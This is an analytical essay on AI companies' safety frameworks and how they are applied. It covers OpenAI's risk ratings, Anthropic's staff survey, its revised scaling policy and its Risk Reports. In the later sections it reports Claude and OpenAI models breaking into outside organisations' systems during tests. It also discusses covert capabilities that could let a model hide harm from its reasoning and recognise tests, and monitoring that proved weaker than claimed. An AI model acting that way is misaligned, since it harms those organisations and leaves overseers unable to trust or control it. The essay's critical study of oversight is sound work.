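OpenAI made a similar decision in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, the level that requires stronger safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice. The test results were mixed:

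- On questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42 percent.
- On questions about practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, it scored above 63 percent, a mark that only about a fifth of the experts beat, but below the experts' consensus score of 80 percent.
- On ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly. OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.
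- Seven experts who tried it for several hours thought it could help people with laboratory experience a great deal. They also found errors that could set a moderately experienced person back by months.

OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor, but OpenAI believed that several together could put a model over the threshold. Considering the improvements together is useful because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one might never notice that its models have become dangerous.

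The same reasoning raises doubts about OpenAI's decision in April to release o3 without treating it as High. SecureBio tested both models and found ChatGPT agent roughly level with o3 on tasks that did not depend much on finding and combining sources. ChatGPT agent's new browsing ability was a reason to be more cautious in July, but OpenAI could have applied its argument about small steps in April too.

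OpenAI's staff argued that the company did not need proof of danger to justify the decision. Fortune (2025) quoted one employee as saying that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same. The following month, OpenAI made the same decision for GPT-5.

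### Asking the staff

Anthropic's AI research tests were no longer much use, so it surveyed its employees about whether Opus 4.5, and later Opus 4.6, could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool | 16, from a wider range of roles |
| Question | Could the model completely automate a junior AI researcher's job? | Could it replace an entry-level researcher after up to three months' work on its tools? |
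| First answers | None thought it had crossed the threshold; 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 said this was unlikely, 3 said it was likely, and 2 said it was already possible |
| Median estimate of productivity gain | 100% | 100% |
| Result Anthropic reported | 0 of 18 thought it had crossed | 0 of 16 thought it had crossed |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic decided in advance that its staff survey would count as evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold if fewer than half the staff thought it could automate the job and their median estimate was that it made them less than three times as productive. The company set no such rule for Opus 4.6. The first answers would have met both of the old conditions, since five of 16 staff gave a worrying answer and the median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity.

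Anthropic then contacted those five. It said that several had given inconsistent answers, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. After these conversations, it concluded that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the second survey. The lowest-risk answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50 percent, so an employee who saw a 45 percent chance would have had to give the same answer as one who saw a 1 percent chance. METR also doubted that staff could estimate such things well, because its own research had found that people misjudge how much AI affects their work.

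The wording may have influenced the answers too. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model required ASL-4. The most important question appeared in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so it could correct overestimates of risk but not underestimates.

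One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR considered it inaccurate to report that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR, which had read only summaries of the conversations, saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed staff hard to change their answers.

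METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but largely because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR's criticism carries some weight because Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed it to be published unredacted.

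In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to Anthropic's use of a staff survey. He still thought releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct, but warned that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a more capable model.

Anthropic's decision about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI research threshold mattered less because crossing it would have required little that the company was not already doing. A model that crossed the threshold would need ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. In 2025 Anthropic had written a pilot report of this kind for Opus 4, although it judged that model to be below the threshold. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised similar reports for all frontier models more capable than that one, to comply "without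 making difficult calls about edge cases". It published one for Opus 4.6 within days of the model's release.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the attackers in past cyberattacks that caused severe harm had needed three skills: finding serious flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI tested each skill and set a "canary threshold", or early warning level, for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model could carry out such attacks against well-defended targets, though the results did not prove that it could.

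OpenAI had judged the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High and had found it not consistent enough. The new model did little or no better on at least two of the tests. Both models did equally well on professional hacking puzzles, and on the test of consistency the new model succeeded 90 percent of the time and the old one 87 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so if both models took the same test, the gap was about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck.

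OpenAI and its critics then argued about whether the High rating also required safeguards against harmful behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI said the rating required them only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged, deep in its safety report, that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded that the wording was clear.

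The dispute could also have legal consequences, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported that a watchdog group alleged OpenAI had broken the law, which could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

OpenAI read the test results cautiously and its own rule narrowly, and both readings were compatible with releasing the model. The High rating did not stop the release because OpenAI had safeguards against misuse by hackers. A broader reading of the rule would also have required safeguards against the model's own behaviour. OpenAI may sincerely have intended the narrower meaning, but it clarified the wording when the broader one would have been an obstacle to release, and no independent body existed to settle the question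 beforehand.

### xAI's numerical limit

Even a numeric threshold may leave room for interpretation. In August 2025 xAI adopted a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent, a week later.

xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in such a model, since it can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. The objection is a good one if the limit is there to prevent people from losing control of AI, but it matters less if the aim is to stop chatbots from misleading their users. Either way, nobody had to dispute the score. xAI could release the model simply by deciding which models the rule covered.

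xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but treats it as falling just below the limit, so the figure is presumably the rate of dishonesty. The model complied, but a result one point under the limit is little evidence of whether a model is safe. xAI may have made the model more honest in general, or may have trained it until it passed this test. Gallagher's organisation campaigns for stricter rules and is the only source here for both cases.

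### What precautionary activation does to incentives

A developer with affordable safeguards has much less reason to avoid worrying test results if it can activate those safeguards as a precaution. It then doesn't have to announce that the model is dangerous or delay the release because of such a result.

It also makes further testing less useful to the developer. Suppose the tests so far leave a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost the developer $1,000 million, as in the earlier cost model, and that safeguards would prevent the whole loss. The table shows what a perfect test would be worth, in millions of dollars, to a developer free to choose its response.

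| Cost of safeguards, including delay | Best choice without the test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Use safeguards | 5 |
| 500 | Either | 250 |
| 1,500 | Release without safeguards | 0 |

If the safeguards cost $10 million, the test would help only if it showed that the developer did not need them. That would happen half the time, for an average saving of $5 million, and a large laboratory trial might cost more than that. If the safeguards cost $1,500 million, they would cost more than the loss they prevent, so the developer would release the model without them whatever the test showed. If a rule made the developer act on a bad result, testing would bring an expected loss of $250 million. Testing is therefore worth most to a developer when the cost of safeguards is between these extremes.

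Anthropic has continued to test models that already have ASL-3 protections, and has several reasons to do so. A model can still reach a higher threshold, where the existing protections would not be enough. Clear evidence of danger could also persuade governments and other companies to act. If testing clearly showed that a model was safe, Anthropic could remove protections that block legitimate biology research.

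Once a developer has activated safeguards as a precaution, its argument that the model is safe depends mainly on those safeguards. The developer can then reasonably shift some effort from measuring the model's dangerous capabilities to testing whether an attacker could get past the safeguards. If it cuts back on capability evaluations without putting more effort into testing the safeguards, precautionary activation could leave the public less safe than it appears.

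### Whether caution depends on cost

The cases fit the idea that developers are more cautious when caution is cheap:

| Model and threshold | Required response | Was it ready? | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | ASL-3 protections | Yes | Used them without deciding whether the model had crossed |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | Safeguards for High | Yes | Treated the model as High |
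| GPT-5.3-Codex, misuse by hackers | Safeguards for High | Yes | Treated the model as High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, harmful behaviour by the model | Further safeguards, according to critics | Disputed | Said the requirement did not apply |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | ASL-3 security and a risk report | Security in place, report close to publication | Judged the model to be below the threshold, but published the report |
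| Claude Opus 4.6, state weapons programmes | ASL-4 protections | No | Judged the model to be below the threshold |
| Grok Code Fast 1, dishonesty | No release | Not applicable | Said the limit did not apply |

Anthropic's two decisions on Opus 4.6 offer the best comparison, because the company, model and date were the same. Anthropic was uncertain about both thresholds. It acted as though the model might have crossed the AI research threshold, where doing so required only a report. It took no similar step on the threshold for state weapons programmes, where it would have needed protections that it could not build in time.

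But the evidence also differed. On AI research, the model had passed most of the tests meant to rule out danger. On weapons, biologists using it still had 6.6 critical failures on average, far more than the cut-off of 1.8. So a company that ignored costs might have made the same two decisions.

Safeguards may also be ready because a developer is cautious. Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards because it expected its next models to need them, so the safeguards were ready partly because the company already took the danger seriously. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need to know what each safeguard cost and when it was ready. Anthropic has published the computing cost of its classifiers, but that is only part of the cost of ASL-3.

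Later decisions in 2026 continued the pattern. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity ability. These safeguards built on those OpenAI had developed for GPT-5.3-Codex. In April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 under ASL-3, the same level as Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), a summary by the technology website All Things How.

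No developer in these cases held back a model because it could not rule out a dangerous ability and had no safeguards for it. That situation would be the hardest test of a developer's caution, and the only one in which a safeguard-conditioned pause would require the developer to hold a model back.

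## Changing the rule when compliance becomes expensive

A developer that has found a dangerous ability in its model can still avoid a pause by changing the policy that requires one. Companies need to revise their policies because they wrote the first ones with little experience of testing or safeguards. Anthropic revised its policy seven times between October 2024 and May 2026. It made some requirements stricter but loosened several of the most expensive ones, and in February 2026 it gave up its general promise to pause.

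### Why a revisable promise weakens preparation

A promise to pause costs a developer little until it has to pause, and by then changing the rule may be cheaper than obeying it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. In the cost model, an unprepared developer that finds the ability loses $3,000 million if it pauses. If it instead changes the rule and releases its AI model, it loses $1,200 million, including $200 million from damage to its reputation.

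The earlier calculation assumed that the developer was certain it could do this. Suppose instead that it sees a probability q of being able to change the rule. A find then costs it 3,000 − 1,800q on average, in millions of dollars, and the expected cost of neither preparing nor testing thoroughly is:

0.5 × [0.2 × (3,000 − 1,800q) + 0.8 × 1,000] = 700 − 180q

Preparing and testing thoroughly still costs $640 million, because a prepared developer faces only a four-week pause and has no reason to change the rule. Doing neither costs less once q is above one-third. Managers will therefore stop preparing if they see more than a one-in-three chance that the company will abandon its promise, even if they don't intend to break it.

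The threat of public criticism does little to prevent this. If the developer is sure it can change the rule, the damage to its reputation would have to exceed $1,400 million before preparing paid off. A developer that runs only cursory tests has a 10 percent chance of finding the ability, so it is unlikely to face the criticism.

### Telling a correction from an escape

Loosening a rule sometimes improves it. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six. Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, but said the short interval had forced teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. In the same revision, it stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself and survive unaided as a trigger for ASL-3. It also added a stricter requirement to make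 a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

Several kinds of evidence help to separate a company that is correcting a bad rule from one that is escaping a good one:

| Evidence | Suggests a correction | Suggests an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | No model is close to breaking the old rule | A model is about to break it |
| Reason | The company has learned something about the danger or the safeguard | The company cannot comply, or complying costs too much |
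| Direction | Some requirements become stricter | Only the expensive requirements change, and all become looser |
| Replacement | Another measure covers the same danger | Nothing does |
| Disclosure | The company explains the change prominently | Readers have to compare versions to find it |

The timing of a rule change can be misleading, because a company learns most about a safeguard while building it, often just before the deadline. It would help to know whether the company was complying with the old rule the day before the change, but outsiders can seldom find out.

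### The promise to define ASL-4

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". This was meant to keep the rules one level ahead of the models. It also mattered for preparation, because a company cannot budget for requirements it has not written.

In March 2025 Anthropic announced in its changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. It explained that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

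Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) presented this as a broken promise. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later added that its current policy did define the thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to warn of ASL-4 abilities.

Both had a point. The policy in force when Opus 4 was released described capabilities that would require ASL-4, and Anthropic said it had ruled out that the model needed that standard. But the policy lacked the promised tests, and for most of the safeguards Anthropic wrote only that it planned to "add more information about what those entail". Anthropic disclosed the change in the changelog, but the summary on its website mentioned the new promise without mentioning that the old one had been removed.

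Anthropic's spokesperson also disputed that the company could change its policy at any time, saying the board has to approve any change. Board approval makes a casual change less likely, but it offers less protection when the company's leaders agree that a requirement has become too expensive.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

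These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's escape clause, which did not require the company to stay ahead of the careless rival. But the minimum standard still depends on how careless the rival is. A company has less reason to prepare than before only if it expects to reach a threshold second.

### The change to ASL-3 security

Anthropic's amendment of 14 May 2025 is the hardest of these changes to defend on timing, because the company released Opus 4 eight days later. The company's security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment extended the exclusion to every employee who could get access to the systems that process the model weights.

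Anthropic justified the change by the nature of the dangers. Its biology threshold concerns large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft by one of a few skilled employees. Its lower threshold for AI research concerns sabotage by the model, which can occur without anyone stealing the model.

One critic disagreed with both arguments. He had some sympathy for the biology argument, but warned that thieves might steal a model for other reasons and that it could then spread widely, greatly increasing the risk. He objected more strongly to the AI research argument, because a stolen model that could do a junior researcher's work might speed up a less careful developer. He also pointed out that criminals often break into companies by taking over an employee's account. If the standard no longer covers employees with access,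 it may not protect much against the criminals it still covers. Anthropic did not publish the number of such employees.

The critic suspected that Anthropic had not met the old standard, because otherwise it would not have needed to change it. He acknowledged other explanations, such as temporary measures being too expensive to keep. Another commenter defended late changes in general, because a company may understand a poorly known risk better as the decision approaches. He still suggested a public comment period before a change takes effect, which would have let outsiders examine Anthropic's reasons before the release.

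Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could not have protected the weights from skilled insiders in the time available, which suggests that Anthropic amended the rule at least partly to escape the requirement. Its argument about jailbreaks may be correct, but it would have been just as correct months earlier.

### A separate document for California law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so it could have made Anthropic's RSP promises legally enforceable. But Anthropic addresses the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic explained that it wanted the RSP to focus on the most severe dangers, such as threats to human existence, and that laws like SB 53 define catastrophic risk differently.

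The separation makes the RSP easier to change, because the company can drop a voluntary promise without necessarily altering the document it uses to comply with the law. It could also encourage more ambitious voluntary promises, since a company might avoid promising anything difficult if breaking the promise were illegal. Even the legal document gives limited protection against revision, because SB 53 lets the developer choose the thresholds.

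### What RSP 3.0 changed

Anthropic had described its earlier policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what others did from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

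| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Anthropic halts release or training | Anthropic promises delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
| Security against hackers working for states | Required at the higher AI research threshold | Recommended for the industry |
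| AI research thresholds | One for replacing a junior researcher, one for dramatically faster progress | Only the second remains |
| Written case that the model's own goals are not a danger | Required at the junior-researcher threshold | Recommended for the industry |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Regular account of overall risk | None | A Risk Report every three to six months |

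Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place, so the change mainly affected models it had not yet built. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the yearly review of its procedures and the channel for staff to report violations.

Anthropic's new Risk Reports cover all of its public models, and internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks. Each report has to explain why the company thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is a considerable change from 2023, when Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one.

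Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the first, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Under the second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

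In the cost model, a week's pause costs least in these situations, because either nobody is close behind or the rivals are bearing similar costs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with one careless competitor, the situation that originally made a unilateral pause controversial. A third promise, to match a competitor's better safeguard where this costs no more than it cost the competitor, requires no delay.

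Anthropic made three smaller revisions that spring. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which preserves the option but gives staff no particular reason to prepare for a pause. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

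### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The argument may be right, but it was not new. METR had proposed an escape clause for this purpose in 2023, and Karnofsky said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery either. One reader also objected that a company's caution can change. If a careful developer speeds up to keep pace with a careless one, its greater caution becomes a weaker reason to want it to stay in the race.

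Anthropic had learned more that supported its second reason, which was that test results near a threshold were too ambiguous to persuade governments and competitors to act. This is a good reason to expect less from a unilateral pause as a warning to the world, but a weaker reason to drop the pause as a precaution, because the old policy already required Anthropic to assume danger when it could not rule it out.

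The third reason was that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND, an American research institute, which had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In May 2025 Anthropic had still called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", although it had not yet defined the most demanding ones. Nine months later it wrote that the stronger ones "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action".

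Karnofsky's fourth reason was that the prospect of a forced pause was distorting the company's assessment of risk. He also explained why Anthropic did not keep the promise until it had to use the escape clause. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and the other around whatever would make risk very low. He thought a last-minute change would also look worse and teach other companies that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He expected that Anthropic's use of the clause would alarm nobody, because the evidence of danger would still be ambiguous.

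By the standards in the earlier table, version 3.0 has features of both a correction and an escape. Anthropic announced it openly, explained it at length and added reporting duties. But it made the change because compliance had become too hard, when its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. The public can learn about a danger from the reports, but the reports don't reduce it as the missing safeguards would have. Whether Anthropic gave up a good rule depends on whether a pause by one company would have made the world safer, which neither side can show.

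### Whether the promise had been binding

The angriest replies came from people who had believed the promise. One critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he had accused Anthropic of breaking a vaguer commitment not to push AI capabilities forward, they had answered that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. He argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that. Another critic said that people had based career decisions on the promise.

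Karnofsky accepted in his essay that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he said that he had always expected large changes to a first attempt at a new kind of policy, and that he was surprised by how few critics could say exactly who had promised what.

The wording of the 2023 policy supports the critics. Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling" whenever its safety measures fell behind, and that it expected most updates to be "incremental". The only stated exception involving competitors was for an extreme emergency. By 2025 the wider escape clause had made the promise conditional, but Anthropic had put that clause in a footnote and still described the policy as a public commitment. Few readers would have learned from this presentation that the company might not pause, although a careful reader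 could have.

Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient. Version 3.0 fits that prediction, except that Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had already paid for. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with building those safeguards, but wrote that it had changed some requirements "when inconvenient" and was now giving up on hard commitments.

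### Honesty or a promise nobody expects to keep

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is a more favourable reply. Their initial reaction was "rather negative" but became more positive as they studied the policy. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added.

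They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and they doubted that admitting to high risk in a report would have the same effect. They also pointed out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and lower them if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them only if competitors are careful or far behind.

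Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. These promises would cost far less than a pause, so the company would have less reason to abandon them later. They also argued that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone.

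Their preference for honesty is most convincing where the old promise had stopped influencing anyone. The cost model suggests that preparation collapses well before everyone is sure the company will abandon a rule, and Karnofsky's description of the work on ASL-4 is consistent with that. Dropping a promise that staff no longer believe has little direct effect on preparation. The larger loss may come with the next promise, because staff and outsiders have now seen Anthropic give one up. Anthropic tried to limit this by saying that it would "strive to avoid" weakening its new public goals simply because it could not meet them. That rightly separates correcting a goal from escaping it, but Anthropic still decides which of the two a change is.

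### What other developers have done since

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without adding the same transparency. The later changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are narrower than what they feared. In February 2026, OpenAI said that one of its safeguard requirements applied to fewer models than critics thought. In April, Google DeepMind reduced the range of model updates that require a full risk assessment. Both changes make it less likely that a company will have to halt, but neither removes a promise to halt, and no public evidence connects either one to Anthropic's decision.

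The firmest commitment now comes from the European Union's Code of Practice, rather than the companies' own frameworks. Signatories still judge for themselves whether a model's risks are acceptable, but they have committed to stop if the risks are unacceptable, and they cannot undo that commitment by editing their own policies.

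## What Anthropic did after dropping its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Comparing its conduct before and after that date is a rough test of what each side predicted. Its safety reports should have become franker if the threat of a pause had distorted its assessments, and its safety work should have slackened if the threat had driven investment.

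Anthropic was franker in its reports in some ways, though outside reviewers still found the evidence in them too weak. Its safety work did not visibly decline, and in November it delayed its next AI model although it no longer had a general rule requiring such delays. But serious incidents, a stock market listing and the arrival of much more capable models all happened in the same nine months, and any of these could have had similar effects.

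### What a Risk Report contains

A system card describes one model at release and records whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed each threshold, while a Risk Report covers the company's most important models together and estimates how much danger they pose. The second Risk Report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, is 186 pages long and covers models up to 15 July. It addresses three dangers: models that deliberately cause lasting damage, automate AI research, or help people make chemical or biological weapons. For each, it sets out what the models can do, what protections exist and how much risk remains.

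The chapter on misalignment has the most formal argument. Anthropic considers misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. It breaks down the risk from each in the same way:

risk = chance that it exists × harm expected if it does × share of the harm that goes unprevented

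In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Much of the case depends on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do something harmful without revealing it in their written reasoning or their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. The models did badly on Anthropic's tests for these capabilities, but Mowshowitz points out that a model with them might also recognise a test.

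### Higher ratings and unprompted disclosures

Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment has risen:

| Report | Most capable models covered | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Public models of summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| First Risk Report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| Second Risk Report, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

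Anthropic may have raised the rating because its models had become more capable, rather than because it had become more candid. Mowshowitz thinks the improvement from Opus 4.6 to the later Mythos Preview was equal to several ordinary releases. But he also notes that Anthropic's argument in August led to a rating of "very low", and that the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. It could have kept the old rating if it had wanted the most flattering one it could defend.

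The mistakes Anthropic disclosed are better evidence of frankness. It reported that AI agents had been given access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions, and that it had trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour. It also disclosed that its training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, concluded that Anthropic was revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, though his praise assumes that the company was not leaving out anything worse.

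ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and discovering it led the company to raise its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed the gap in mid-August 2026, so the gap must have opened by September 2025, when the promise to pause was still in force. The promise did not prevent the gap or help Anthropic notice it.

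Anthropic had also started writing more detailed reports before it dropped the pause commitment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) describes the work as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose, so the old policy deserves some credit for this kind of report.

### METR's October review

METR could compare the August report with material that Anthropic had not published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

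METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It based this mainly on the models' still-limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

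The public report was therefore less frank than the internal one, although Anthropic gave METR the internal one and let it publish this criticism. METR's reason for agreeing is also temporary. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot do enough harm, each more capable model weakens the case, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay equally good. In May, METR had similarly agreed with the conclusion of the first Risk Report's chapter on automated research but found the evidence inadequate.

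Events over the summer had already given outsiders reason to doubt the monitoring. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found after collecting more records for METR in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

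### Declaring a threshold crossed

Karnofsky had described pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models fell short of two high thresholds, one of them for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Under the 2025 policy, crossing that threshold could have forced a halt. Williams and Freund explain that the 2026 policy only commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety plan. Acknowledging that a model has crossed the threshold therefore has much milder consequences for the company.

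On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met its policy's threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended filing for the company's share sale. The policy treats the threshold as met if one model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is substantially due to AI. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

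Anthropic's early declaration, based partly on a forecast, is what one would expect if the old penalty had been discouraging such admissions. But Anthropic had revised the definition of the threshold since February, so it was not applying quite the same test. Companies that sell shares to the public can also be sued for omitting important risks, and Anthropic's filings became more candid in stages. On 26 October it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

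METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

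Readers cannot check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the public can see little of the evidence behind the franker conclusions.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

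The plan Williams and Freund refer to is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic introduced it with version 3.0 of its policy. The company says that falling short of the goals would "reflect poorly" on it, so it is still under public pressure to meet them, but without the threat of a halt if it doesn't.

| Goal | Record in 2026 |
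|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" research projects on very strong security | Met by 2 April; more detailed goals replaced it |
| Write an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve safeguards | Met by 2 April |
| Set a further goal on data retention | Dropped on 5 May |
| First phase of the moonshot projects, due 15 May | Changed on 5 May; new date 30 September |
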